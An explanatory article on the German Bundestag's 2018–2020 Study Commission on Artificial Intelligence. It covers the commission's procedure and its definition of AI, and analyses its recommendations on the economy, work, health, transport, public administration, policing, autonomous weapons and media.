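# The German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence and its final report of 2020

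## How the commission worked and what it meant by AI

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. From September 2018 to October 2020, nineteen members of parliament and nineteen outside experts studied how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect society, the economy and the environment, and what lawmakers should do about it. Their final report, Bundestag printed paper 19/23700, is about 800 pages long. Besides recommendations, it contains 71 objections by commission members to parts of the report, so a given passage may not reflect the view of every member.

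### An advisory body with party seats

The Bundestag has had study commissions (Enquete-Kommissionen) since 1969. They prepare decisions on broad and difficult subjects. Members of parliament sit on them alongside outsiders, on equal terms according to a Bundestag brochure. The commissions are governed by § 56 of the rules of procedure, which is quoted in full in the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2014), a chapter of its data handbook. The Bundestag may set up a commission at any time and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. The parliamentary groups (roughly, the parties in the chamber) agree on the commission's members. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its strength. The commission must report early enough for a debate before the parliamentary term ends.

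The rule does not oblige anyone to act on a report, and the handbook's tables list many reports that ended with a debate after which the Bundestag "took note". A recommendation becomes law only if someone turns it into a bill and finds a majority. In the 1990s, for example, a commission on the legacy of the East German dictatorship proposed a public foundation in an interim report, several parliamentary groups introduced a joint bill, and the Bundestag passed it in April 1998. The AI commission also addressed many of its proposals to bodies outside the Bundestag. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat on the commission, listed the federal government, the federal states and the European Union as addressees too. A proposal to make computer science compulsory in schools, for instance, would be up to the states, which write the curricula.

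The written mandate for the commission almost certainly dates from 26 June 2018, and the vote to set up the commission from 28 June. The English executive summary of the report gives 26 June as the founding date (Bundestag, 2020). But in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), a press release of 28 June, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, announced that the Bundestag had set up the commission "today", and the record of that day's sitting lists the motion as item 5 (Bundestag, 2018). A sister motion with the next paper number, the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Berufliche Bildung in der digitalen Arbeitswelt“* (2018), is dated 26 June. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) signed the motion for the AI commission together with the liberal FDP and the left-wing Die Linke. The Greens and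 the right-wing AfD did not sign it but took seats on the commission.

Under its mandate, the commission was to reach a common understanding of AI, examine its present and future effects, and draw up recommendations. It was also to identify where state action was needed at national, European and international level, according to the mandate as quoted in a Bundestag paper of April 2020. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, wrote that the members had two years to clarify what AI actually is.

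The commission's "outside experts" were not members of parliament, but the parties' parliamentary groups each sent their own. Two weeks before the first meeting, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion presented its four experts in *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018): the roboticist Sami Haddadin, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital-society network D21, and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen. A membership list of June 2020, the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), places every expert under a group, and a count gives seven for CDU/CSU, four for the SPD and two for each of the other four. The total of nineteen is more than double the normal ceiling of nine in the handbook's version of § 56.

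### From six project groups to one paper

The commission first met on 27 September 2018 (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). Daniela Kolbe of the SPD chaired it. Over two years the full commission and its subgroups met 94 times, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled verbatim extracts from the report. In June 2019 the full commission opened part of its eleventh meeting to the public and heard Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg on justice and non-discrimination, according to its agenda (Bundestag, 2019).

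Most of the report, however, began in the six project groups, each covering one field of AI use. Three groups worked first, followed by the other three, and each parliamentary group chaired one of the six.

| Project group | Chair | Interim summary published |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | 18 December 2019 |
| Government | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | 18 December 2019 |
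| Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | 18 December 2019 |
| Work, education and research | René Röspel (SPD) | 25 September 2020 |
| Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | 25 September 2020 |
| Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | 25 September 2020 |

According to the June 2020 list, every project group had thirteen full seats: five for the CDU/CSU, three for the SPD, two for the AfD and one for each of the other parties. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD could therefore outvote the rest when they agreed, but neither could pass a text alone.

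The first wave of project groups worked during 2019. The group on AI and work, education and research belonged to the second wave and met from October 2019 to June 2020. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) gives the group's results as of 7 September. The commission released this summary and the second wave's two others on 25 September, and the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion issued a press release about them, *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), the same day. All six summaries are short and either have "preliminary" in their titles or present results from that stage. The project groups' full reports came out only with the final report. Even so, in the Bundestag paper of April 2020, members questioning the government wanted the first three sets of recommendations put into practice at once.

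The commission then gathered the subjects common to all the project groups' discussions in a general report (Mantelbericht), with chapters on data, risk, law, ethics, society, sustainability and research. The final report opens with this general report, followed by the six project group reports.

The coronavirus pandemic began during the second round of project groups. The groups moved to video conferences, and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. It cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland and gave up the focus groups it had planned. It also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus to its general report.

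The influence of public consultation on the report is harder to trace. The commission put its experts' presentations online, opened a digital platform for citizens in spring 2020, and presented its findings by livestream on 28 September. Viewers could send in questions through the platform, according to the Bundestag's programme, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020). In its account of the consultation, the commission thanks citizens for valuable contributions but does not name any passage that they changed. The timing suggests that their influence was modest, since three project groups had published their preliminary results before the platform opened, and the commission was finalising the full text by the day of the livestream, as Steier wrote.

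Steier also expected publication on 26 October, but the sources disagree on the date. MIRMI's *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, a notice from Haddadin's robotics institute in Munich, gives 26 October, but it links to an announcement whose German title means that the commission *adopts* its final report. The English summary is dated 27 October, and the European Commission gives that day for the presentation. According to the Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), Kolbe handed the report to Wolfgang Schäuble, the President of the Bundestag, on 28 October. Schröder and Röspel give the same day for its publication as paper 19/23700. The commission most likely adopted the report on the 26th, and it was handed over and officially published on the 28th.

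### What "the commission recommends" means

The commission adopted the main text of the report by majority. Members who rejected a passage or wanted to qualify it could add a dissenting opinion (Sondervotum), which the report prints under their names. Other members could reply to a dissent. The report contains 71 dissents but only six replies.

Milder disagreement had already appeared in 2019. A footnote in the business group's interim summary, *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse*, records that a minority wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good. The footnote does not name the minority's members, so it is much less useful for identifying who held which position than a dissenting opinion in the final report, which gives names.

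The executive summary's first chapter of recommendations, on data, has a footnote pointing to a dissent from the CDU/CSU group. The dissent also covers the recommendations in the general report's chapter on law. Eight members of parliament and six of the seven experts on the CDU/CSU list signed it, so on this point at least, most of the experts agreed with the group that had named them. "The majority" was therefore not always the governing majority, since here the largest group in the Bundestag objected to text that the commission had adopted.

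The total of 71 is a poor measure of how divided the commission was, because a dissent may reject a whole chapter or qualify a sentence, and a single document can cover two chapters, as the CDU/CSU one does. Where there is no dissent, no member thought the passage worth a printed objection, but members may have agreed with it or accepted it as part of a trade. Röspel more or less described such trading in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), where he listed recommendations that his group had been able to "achieve" in the commission. Among them was more co-determination, the legal right of works councils to take part in certain company decisions. Schröder went through 21 demands of his union, ver.di, and judged that the commission had met fifteen fully, four in part and two not at all. He had taken part in the commission, and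 a Christian Democrat might well have judged the results differently.

When the executive summary quotes certain recommendations in shortened form, it puts the words "Study Commission" in square brackets. The original presumably had "project group" there. If so, a project group of thirteen people first wrote each of these recommendations.

Some of the commission's recommendations are definite, while others call only for an inquiry. On page 78, for example, the commission wants someone to examine whether, and how far, it would make sense to punish people who deliberately re-identify anonymised data. Lawmakers can follow that advice without changing any law. *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten*, a 2021 article on forty years of study commission reports about information technology, finds that recent reports in general give members of parliament fewer concrete recommendations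 than older ones did.

### A report about learning systems

The commission was told to clarify what AI is, but it declined to define the term and offered a "clarification" instead. In the summary, it explains that members kept criticising the term as awkward, emotionally charged and likely to raise both hopes and fears too high. Chapter 1 of the general report, in Schröder and Röspel's extracts, describes AI systems as intelligent systems that humans design from hardware or software, and that take in and analyse data to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world. This looks very much like a definition, and a circular one, because it relies on the word "intelligent", which is what the reader wanted explained.

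The narrower term, "learning system", is more informative. The commission wrote that humans supply only the starting configuration of such a system, which then trains on data to find out how to do its task and continuously adapts how it works. Taken literally, "continuously" would exclude a program that its makers train once and then freeze, which the commission can hardly have intended. The commission added that people often find a learning system's behaviour hard to follow. From page 50 on, the report uses "AI system" to mean a learning system. Older expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, appear mainly for contrast. For example, the lawyers explain that officials can trace the reasons behind an expert system's decision but usually cannot do so with a neural network.

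The commission also confined itself to weak AI, its term for systems that do particular tasks, and considered only those already in use or realistic "within the next few years". Its reasons, also on page 50, are that no existing system comes anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagree about how near any system could come, and that such a development "is regarded as very unlikely" in the short or medium term. Later progress has made that last judgement harder to defend.

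The argument depends on its third step, which is weakly supported. The commission wrote "is regarded as" without identifying who holds the view, and it did not define "short" or "medium term" in years. Even if something is unlikely soon, leaving it aside is justified only if preparation can safely wait, and a sceptic would want to see that assumption defended. Still, the choice suited the commission's task, since members had two years to advise a parliament on hospitals, tax offices and railways, which were buying weak systems. It also fits the report's tone. The commission called AI "the next stage of digitisation" and, in the end, a tool, and in the ethics chapter it warned readers not to take words such as "learning" and "judging" in their human sense.

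### Looking ahead to 2030

Within that boundary, the commission still had to address the future, and each project group did so differently. The business group assessed the present and agreed on an objective for 2030. It then worked through scenarios for start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, and corporations. Next, it analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats (SWOT) of research, the three types of company, and selected sectors such as manufacturing, finance and farming. It drew its recommendations from this work.

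The health group surveyed applications in diagnosis, therapy and nursing, then also did a SWOT analysis for Germany as a whole. The work group started from use cases in firms, offices, schools and universities that were already using or trying AI. It then set out a vision of work, education and research in 2030 and discussed what would speed or slow progress towards it. The mobility group wrote visions of future transport before going through road, rail, air and water. The executive summary describes no comparable exercise for the government and media groups, which organised their reports around areas of administration and particular problems, such as deep fakes (convincingly faked recordings).

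None of these methods produces a forecast in the ordinary sense. A use case shows what is possible now, a SWOT analysis sorts present conditions, and a vision describes a state that the group writing it wants or thinks attainable. In the summary's account of the project groups' methods, the only target year is 2030, which applies to the business group's objective and the work group's vision, and no outlook has a probability. The phrase "very unlikely", used of human-level AI, is a judgement of likelihood without a figure or deadline. Readers can therefore check in 2030 whether Germany reached a goal that the commission set, but not whether the commission was well calibrated, because it did not say how likely it thought success was.

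According to Steier's account of the preliminary results, the work group called reliable forecasts of AI's effect on employment indispensable and recommended that researchers, trade associations and unions monitor the labour market sector by sector to get them.

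## Outlooks for business, work, health and transport

### Business: a picture of 2030

Some members of the commission's business group expected AI to raise productivity and improve people's lives, while others expected it to worsen problems that digitisation had already caused, for instance in the labour market. They also disagreed about whether an AI system is value-neutral, an "empty shell" that people can fill with good or bad purposes. Both sides could cite studies. But according to the interim summary that the Bundestag published in December 2019, the group had no generally accepted data on future productivity growth, or on which effects came from AI rather than from digitisation in general. It therefore asked for a database on AI's economic effects and for a central steering body with the power to issue instructions. The final report includes both requests.

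The members agreed more readily about Germany's position. They considered German basic research outstanding but said that AI had not yet reached most of the economy. In Schröder and Röspel's extracts from the final report, the group cited an economics ministry study in which 5 per cent of firms said they used AI and 75 per cent said it was not relevant to them. The group blamed the low uptake on the failure to turn pilot projects quickly into large businesses, the late expansion of digital infrastructure, and Europe's lack of control over its own computing power and cloud services. It added that a pioneer in ethics would have poor prospects without technical skill, infrastructure and scalable business models.

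The group described its goal for 2030 as if looking back from that year. In this account, German companies of every size sell AI at home and abroad, and "AI made in Germany" has become an international seal of quality. Schools have long taught computer science and data science. Machines have taken over tasks without replacing people, and employees accept the machines partly because they have a say in their design. Energy use has fallen, and so has inequality as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly income or wealth is distributed. Statisticians will be able to check the claim about inequality, but a fall would be weak evidence about AI, because taxes, wages and much else also affect the coefficient.

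The group made different recommendations for different types of company in its scenarios. It thought start-ups needed capital and customers, so it proposed public money for venture capital funds and easier access to government contracts. It thought mid-sized firms needed expertise and data, so it recommended advice centres, AI trainers and data pools. It proposed no comparable package for corporations, and it treated the largest data companies, most of them American, mainly as a competitive threat.

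In a data pool, firms that each have too little data to train a good system combine what they have, perhaps through a jointly owned cooperative. One obstacle is that firms are unsure whether sharing data breaks competition law, so the group wanted clearer rules. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, which are real settings, such as a particular hospital or a stretch of motorway, where researchers may test new technology under relaxed rules. It wanted more ambitious "moonshot projects" that would benefit society, such as smooth simultaneous translation.

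The group also saw great potential in a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that save energy and resources, but supported it only if criteria for the brand, which did not yet exist, were defined and enforced. In the general report, the commission quoted a magazine's estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes.

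The federal government planned to spend €3 billion on AI up to 2025. The group acknowledged that this was more than France or Britain planned, but called it comparatively little by standards outside Europe. It cited a comparison by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, according to which the Chinese city of Tianjin alone planned to spend €12.8 billion and the Chinese company Alibaba up to €16 billion. These are announced plans, one of them a private company's, so they are hard to compare with a federal budget, but the gap is large enough that the group's point probably stands. The majority wanted the state to spend considerably more.

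A minority wanted to fund only AI that serves the common good. If a manufacturer sought a grant for software that predicts demand for its own products, the majority could approve it because it makes German industry more competitive, but the minority would first ask who else benefits. The group's text in the final report partly reflects the minority's view. It calls for strategic support for applications that promise social benefit or sustainable value creation, so the manufacturer could still apply on the second ground.

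The majority also listed obstacles to collecting and processing personal data among Europe's disadvantages. The SPD and the Greens replied in a footnote that they did not regard data protection as an obstacle. The group wanted to wait for the European Commission's review of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and then decide whether firms needed reforms to help them comply. It suggested uniform criteria for supervisory authorities and template documents for each sector. The parties in the group seem to have disagreed more about whether data protection was a problem than about what to do, though the argument over data law continued in the general report.

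### Work: the limits of the lesson from history

The Bundestag's summary of the work group's results gives slightly newer figures. In 2020, 6 per cent of German firms used AI, and 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. Because so few firms used AI, the group saw no sound empirical basis for judging how it was changing work, so it turned to history instead.

Earlier waves of automation always created more jobs than they destroyed, though many workers had to move to other kinds of work with different requirements. If AI resembles those earlier technologies, Germany can expect upheaval without a large net loss of employment.

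The group then questioned that condition. Early studies suggested that AI could affect quite different activities, particularly cognitive work, which had so far resisted automation fairly well. The group did not explain why this matters, but presumably such work had absorbed many of the people whom machines displaced. Office jobs can make up for factory jobs lost to robots, but if software takes over the office jobs too, it is less clear where new ones will come from. The work group left open whether new jobs would make up for the losses, while the business group's picture of 2030, in which AI replaces only tasks, rests on the assumption that they will.

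It also described a possible "mismatch", in which some people lose their jobs while employers elsewhere cannot find skilled staff. Retraining is a sensible answer to a mismatch but would do little about a general shortage of jobs. The group wanted employers to pay for training that met their own needs, and public programmes to be open to people whatever their current job. It also called for particular attention to low-skilled and older workers. For schools, it recommended compulsory computer science, lessons about AI in all subjects, and compulsory digital skills in teacher training. It was more cautious about teaching *with* AI and asked for more research on how these systems affect pupils and teachers.

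Assistance systems can relieve people who keep their jobs of heavy or repetitive tasks, but the group worried that they can also drive up the pace, monitor performance more rigidly and devalue experience. Its main remedy was stronger co-determination. Because a learning system, unlike an ordinary machine, may behave differently after further training, the group wanted employees and their representatives to have a say when a company sets the system's goals, and again during its operation and further development. It also wanted them to have a right to initiate training, influence over workloads and easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the public.

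In its final report, the commission called for an "update" of co-determination that would develop the balance between employees' rights and property rights. The commission did not explain, at least in the Bundestag's English summary, where the new balance should lie, which is the point unions and employers would dispute.

The work group wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions. Employers would have to inform the people affected about the purpose and logic of the data a system used. The group also wanted to bar personnel software from using data that people cannot, in principle, deliberately control. The German wording suggests involuntary signals, such as a trembling voice, although the English summary reads as if the rule concerned data that people have lost control of. Human decision-making is a safeguard only if people are willing to overrule the machine, and the commission noted,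 when discussing public offices, that it was unclear how far staff would do so.

Lothar Schröder, who sat on the work group and had been on the board of the union ver.di until September 2019, scored union demands in traffic-light colours. He gave green to early involvement of employees and support for works councils. Four demands got yellow, including a legal right to lifelong training and a separate data protection law for employees. He gave red to two demands, state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers.

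Some of the green ratings look generous. One demand is that more jobs be created than AI destroys, which a commission can only hope for. Another is a binding check for dangers before any use of AI, but the commission wanted to limit special requirements to high-risk applications (final report, p. 64). Schröder and Röspel say they chose their extracts partly for their usefulness to unions and partly by Schröder's personal preferences, so the collection may well make the report look friendlier to labour than it is as a whole.

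The Left's members of parliament Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti and its expert Florian Butollo dissented from the executive summary's chapter on business and work. A footnote lists their names but not their reasons. Tatti and Butollo had also represented the Left on the business group and may well have belonged to its minority on funding. No member from the AfD or the FDP dissented from any chapter of the executive summary. This is only weak evidence that the two parties agreed with the advice on business, work, health or transport, because members could also attach dissents to the project groups' own reports.

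The work group had only begun to discuss the future of social security when it ran out of time, and it suggested that another body take over. The commission therefore recommended setting up an expert commission in the next parliamentary term to examine, among other things, whether vulnerable workers at platform companies should have social insurance cover.

### Health: what AI needs before it can help

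The health group thought many people would see the point of AI more readily when it improved their diagnosis or care. The group gave examples in its interim summary of December 2019, which the Bundestag published. Software can search scans for early signs of cancer, and speech for slight irregularities that point to Alzheimer's disease. In intensive care, automatic monitoring of blood values can reveal sepsis earlier. A project at a hospital in Stuttgart was developing algorithms that forecast a patient's data and give warning before the patient's health declines. In nursing, the group hoped machines would free up time for personal attention and did not want them to replace staff.

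Several of these uses have drawbacks. Doctors need particular tact when they diagnose Alzheimer's early, since they cannot cure it. Predictive systems need samples from healthy people for comparison, and the group asked whether collecting so much more medical data was desirable.

The group believed AI would spread in health care only with secure digital infrastructure, data protection law that opens health data to research while preserving patients' rights, and digital skills among health workers. It put infrastructure first. The association of German university hospitals estimated the shortfall in IT investment at €5 million to €10 million a year for each hospital, a figure the group took from a 2014 paper. The group wanted Germany to raise its rate of IT investment in health care to an "international level" of 4 per cent. In its summary, it did not explain what the 4 per cent was a share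 of or set a date for reaching it. The ten recommendations at the end mention the international level but not the number, which leaves the target open to several interpretations.

In the first of its ten recommendations, the group asked the federal government to draw up a strategy for AI in health within a year, with concrete steps and funding for five years. The next three correspond to the preconditions. Others concern research, start-ups, the needs of patients, and the rules on approval, payment and liability. Approval is difficult because a self-learning system may change after an authority has examined it. The group wanted approval law to provide for such changes and thought that only EU rules could do this effectively. It also suggested considering temporary reimbursement for new technologies during their test phase. On liability, it asked the government to find and close any gaps and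 to consider compulsory insurance for manufacturers. The full commission later judged existing liability law fundamentally suitable and saw no urgent need for special rules on AI.

Under the proposal on research data, a hospital treating a woman for breast cancer, for example, would store her scans, test results and treatment in a standard format that other systems can read. She would then decide whether to release the data for research, and could set limits, perhaps by releasing the scans but not her psychiatric history. If she agreed, the data would go to one of several trust centres, which would either pseudonymise them by replacing her name with a code or anonymise them so that nobody could trace them back to her. The centre would pass the result to a national care register or a network of registers, which would keep the data under strict security. A researcher could then compare how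 well treatments worked for patients with similar tumours, or train a system on their scans.

The woman can later revoke her consent. The trust centre can find a pseudonymised record by its code and have it deleted, but it cannot find an anonymised one, so revocation then only stops further transfers. Deletion also does not remove the record's influence on systems already trained on it. The group addressed neither problem in its summary. Because release is voluntary, patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a system trained on data from those who agree may work less well for those who refuse. A register that included everyone automatically would be more complete, but it would conflict with the "digital sovereignty" that the group wanted patients to keep.

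Researchers who work across several German states also have to deal with differences between federal and state data protection rules. The group wanted a joint working group of the federal government and the states to harmonise these rules quickly. The commission kept both the data release and the harmonisation in its final report, where they appear in the summary's chapter on data. The CDU/CSU's dissent from that chapter extends to the recommendations on law, but it was more likely aimed at passages on data protection in general than at the patients' register.

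### Transport: one system instead of four

In the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the transport group also criticised the separation of systems in Germany, where researchers and funders often looked at one means of transport at a time. It envisioned climate-friendly, comfortable and socially just mobility that everyone could use and afford.

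For someone in a village, this might mean taking a shared car or a driverless bus to the station and a train from there, all booked on one platform. The platform would need standardized data from every operator and a mobile network in the village good enough to run it. The group therefore prioritized digital infrastructure and data exchange. It also wanted tax incentives for private car sharing and for rural pilot projects in public transport to become regular services, for example on fixed routes between transport hubs.

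On road transport, the group concentrated on self-driving and connected vehicles and on more efficient logistics. It asked industry, research institutes and public authorities to work together more closely, and it advised lawmakers to check how far existing liability law went before changing it. The group also warned of rebound effects, in which people travel more because travel has become easier, or computing uses up some of the energy saved. According to the commission's general report, a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, or roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the power used for driving.

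The advice on rail was more direct, and of all the group's proposals it depended least on anyone outside the government. The German network was overloaded, and AI could make trains safer and more reliable. The group recommended that the federal government, as the main shareholder of Deutsche Bahn, oblige the company to introduce available AI as quickly as possible and to set milestones for later uses.

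In aviation, the group thought that many of the gains from AI would come only with a unified European airspace, the long-planned Single European Sky, and it wanted binding worldwide standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization. It made acceptance of pilotless flight conditional on a broad public debate and high ethical standards. AI in shipping was still at an early stage, and the group recommended further developing the software that ports already used for logistics, and using AI to plan maintenance and link ships with other transport.

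Two of the group's general recommendations are in tension. It wanted certification of AI systems to begin with the existing standards for other systems, to avoid slowing development. But it also called for a basic research programme on how to verify and validate AI, because hardly anyone had worked on the question. If so, nobody could yet know whether certification under the existing standards would reveal a learning system's failures, which is a serious gap for a vehicle that carries passengers.

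The group presented its recommendations as joint ones, and its summary contains no minority view. The CDU/CSU dissented from the chapter of the executive summary that includes transport, but its dissent also covers the media group's recommendations on media markets, and it was probably objecting to those.

The pandemic caused the group more difficulty than disagreements between the parties did. Some of its forecasts were out of date by the time the group finished, especially those for aviation and the car industry, and it had no sound studies of whether people would travel differently after the pandemic. The group stood by its recommendations but accepted that later research might change which were most urgent.

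## Government, policing, the military and the media: proposed uses and limits

### Public offices: reasons that a court can check

Companies may use software whose workings nobody fully understands as long as they obey the law, but public authorities have less freedom to do so. Article 19(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives people the right to go to court when the state infringes their rights, and judges can review a decision properly only if they know the reasons for it. The commission based its strictest limit on AI in public administration on this guarantee.

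Much depends on how far the law limits an official's discretion. If a statute requires an office to pay a heating allowance to every household below a certain income, the official checks the income and pays. Lawyers call this a bound decision. If the statute allows the office to waive a fee in cases of hardship, the official has discretion and must weigh the applicant's circumstances. A court can later review whether the official weighed the right ones.

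The commission concluded that, in discretionary cases, authorities may use only systems that reveal the considerations behind each decision. Learning systems did not do so, and the final report rules them out for as long as they remain a black box to outsiders (pp. 76–77, in Schröder and Röspel's extracts). A system that could give its reasons would therefore be admissible, but they would have to be its real reasons, since software can also produce a plausible justification that played no part in the result. Authorities could fully automate bound decisions only where a statute expressly provided for it.

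German law had no rules on software that only advises an official. The commission argued that an authority may need statutory permission to use such software too if the advice itself burdens the person concerned, for instance by restricting the official's freedom to decide. The more routinely officials follow the software, the stronger the case for a statute. If a caseworker accepts 98 out of 100 recommendations, the caseworker may be deferring to the software, or the software may usually be right. Researchers could test this by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many the caseworker catches. The commission wanted studies of officials' autonomy, and its argument implies that lawmakers need the results to know whether to legislate.

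The government group put the limit more bluntly, writing on page 201 that there was currently no way to use a system with a learning component when a decision requires an explanation or involves discretion. Taken literally, this would also rule out systems that only advise officials, but the group presumably meant full automation, because it made several recommendations about officials who work with such advice.

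One proposed limit was a right to object to an AI recommendation. People can use such a right only if they know that a system was involved and have some idea of how it reached its result. According to the Bundestag's English summary, the commission therefore asks that anyone affected by an AI-based decision receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, question the decision.

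The proposed checks for discrimination cover officials as well as software. Where a system helps decide on social benefits, for example, the authority would regularly examine both the system's results and the final human decisions. Testing the software alone would miss cases where it treats two groups of applicants alike but officials overrule it mostly in favour of one.

The group also wanted every state system based on machine learning to be given a risk class, which would determine how transparent the system had to be. A chatbot that gives a town hall's opening hours might need only a label. If a system could do "non-trivial" harm, the authority would have to disclose what data it was built on, what kind of input it takes, how good that input is and what quality criteria apply. Officials who use such a system would need training in the statistical nature of its results. Associations representing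 citizens and disabled people, among others, would have an early say in the choice of criteria and data.

### Policing: a test for each case

The government group discussed three examples of AI in public security: face recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station, where the Federal Police had run a trial with volunteers; predictive policing, which uses past offences to forecast where new ones are likely; and Roborder, an EU-funded project on border surveillance with unmanned vehicles.

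For such uses, the commission wanted the authorities to examine proportionality as well as costs and benefits. Under German constitutional law, a measure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, could not be replaced by a milder measure that works equally well, and brings a gain that justifies the intrusion. The commission also said that police systems must meet particular standards of transparency and must not lead to discrimination.

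Police use of face recognition cannot be judged on costs and benefits alone. In a hypothetical station with 100,000 passengers a day, a system might wrongly flag one in a thousand. If five wanted people passed through and the system recognised four of them, officers would receive about 104 alarms, of which four would be correct. The police might consider that worthwhile, but a proportionality test would also have to include the hundred people whom officers stopped for nothing and the intrusion on everyone else whose face the cameras scanned.

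In predictive policing, when a forecast sends officers to a district more often, they may record more offences there, and the new records then seem to confirm the forecast. To notice this, an authority would have to examine both the software and how the patrols affect the data.

A proportionality test does not rule out any technology in advance, and its outcome depends on how much weight the person applying it gives to security. The Left dissented on policing, even though one of its MPs, Anke Domscheit-Berg, chaired the group.

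### Autonomous weapons: "Ächtung" or ban

Lethal autonomous weapon systems select and attack human targets without a human decision. The government group agreed that states should outlaw them internationally ("ächten"), but its members disagreed about whether negotiators should aim for a ban ("Verbot") (p. 194).

A ban is a legal prohibition, which at international level normally means a treaty. The German word "Ächtung" can mean that too, but it can also mean a shared political condemnation that makes a weapon unacceptable without making it illegal. A government that wants a ban would therefore see a joint declaration as a first step at best, while one that wants an "Ächtung" could consider the declaration sufficient.

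The English summary loses this distinction. Under the heading "International ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems", it says that the federal government must continue to work towards a "worldwide ban". An English reader would conclude that the commission had settled the point on which the group was split. The German wording is more reliable. It also casts doubt on one of Lothar Schröder's traffic-light ratings. He gave green to his union's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, although his own collection of extracts includes the passage from page 194.

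Because the commission wanted as many states as possible to take part, it preferred negotiations under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members include the United States, Russia and China. These members decide by consensus, so a state that wants to build autonomous weapons can block a treaty against them. Willing states could instead negotiate among themselves, as they did over anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. Their treaty could be strict from the start but would not bind states that stayed out. The commission's preference for broad participation therefore made the weaker kind of "Ächtung" more likely.

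The majority rejected purely national rules. Such rules would restrain only Germany, though a supporter could reply that a country is more credible when it asks others to adopt rules it already follows. The majority also supported European security research.

The lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons made the group's discussion harder. Some warships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically once a sailor has switched them on. A broad definition would cover these guns, but one limited to human targets would not. The Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment dated a week before the commission's report came out, discusses definitions directly after its introduction.

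The German government had long called for an international "Ächtung". Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), writing for the Berlin research institute SWP, had already argued that it should first spell out what it meant by "human control", for instance in a strategy document. A commander might release a drone over an area for six hours and leave it to find its own targets. Until Germany decides whether that commander is in control, its diplomats cannot say whether they want to outlaw the drone. The commission endorsed the existing policy by calling on the government to keep working towards an "Ächtung", but it did not settle what "human control" meant.

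The group's remit also included the security of AI systems themselves. An attacker might tamper with the training data, or alter an object slightly so that a system mistakes it for something else. The group wanted the state's algorithmic decision systems to be technically robust, with strong IT security built in from the design stage.

### Media: forgeries, feeds and filters

According to the Bundestag's interim summary of the media group's results, AI was making it cheaper to forge recordings of real people, and the forgeries no longer showed visible traces of editing. Germany had experts who could examine such material, but they were scattered across research departments, newsroom networks and the Federal Criminal Police Office. The group proposed an independent institution to support technical checks of media content, along with more research on detection. Both proposals are in the final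 report.

Newsrooms, prosecutors, companies and ministries could ask this institution for help. If a newsroom received a video two days before an election that appeared to show a candidate taking a bribe, the institution would have to work fast to be useful. It would do little for people who see the video on their phones and never ask anyone whether it is real.

The group expected research, interviews and commentary to remain human work for the time being. In 2020, automated writing meant filling standard phrases with weather data or sports results. The group wanted consistent labels on AI-generated texts. In the final report, it suggested that lawmakers could extend existing labelling rules, and that a label might show whether a person had edited the text, and who. In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) judged that the commission had found no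 convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism.

The proposals on political microtargeting are more specific. A campaign or platform collects information about people, predicts which of them will respond to a message, and shows it only to them. The commission wanted the law to limit the behavioural data anyone may use for this, much like the limits on election advertising by post. The limits would apply to both the advertiser who selects an audience and the platform whose AI decides who sees the advertisement. If they applied only to advertisers, an advertiser could choose a broad audience and leave the profiling to the platform. Users would also be able to find out why they saw a political advertisement.

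The group rejected the strong version of the theory of filter bubbles, in which personalised feeds show people only views they already hold. It opposed state regulation until researchers had established how large the problem was and what harm it did. It also considered the effect of microtargeting on votes under-researched, but recommended limiting microtargeting at once. The difference is defensible because a limit on data protects privacy even if the advertisements persuade nobody, whereas rules for news feeds interfere with what people read.

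The group was similarly hesitant about making users label social bots, automated accounts that can pass for people. Nobody could identify such bots reliably, so readers might wrongly trust every account without a label. The draft of a new media treaty between the German states already included a labelling requirement.

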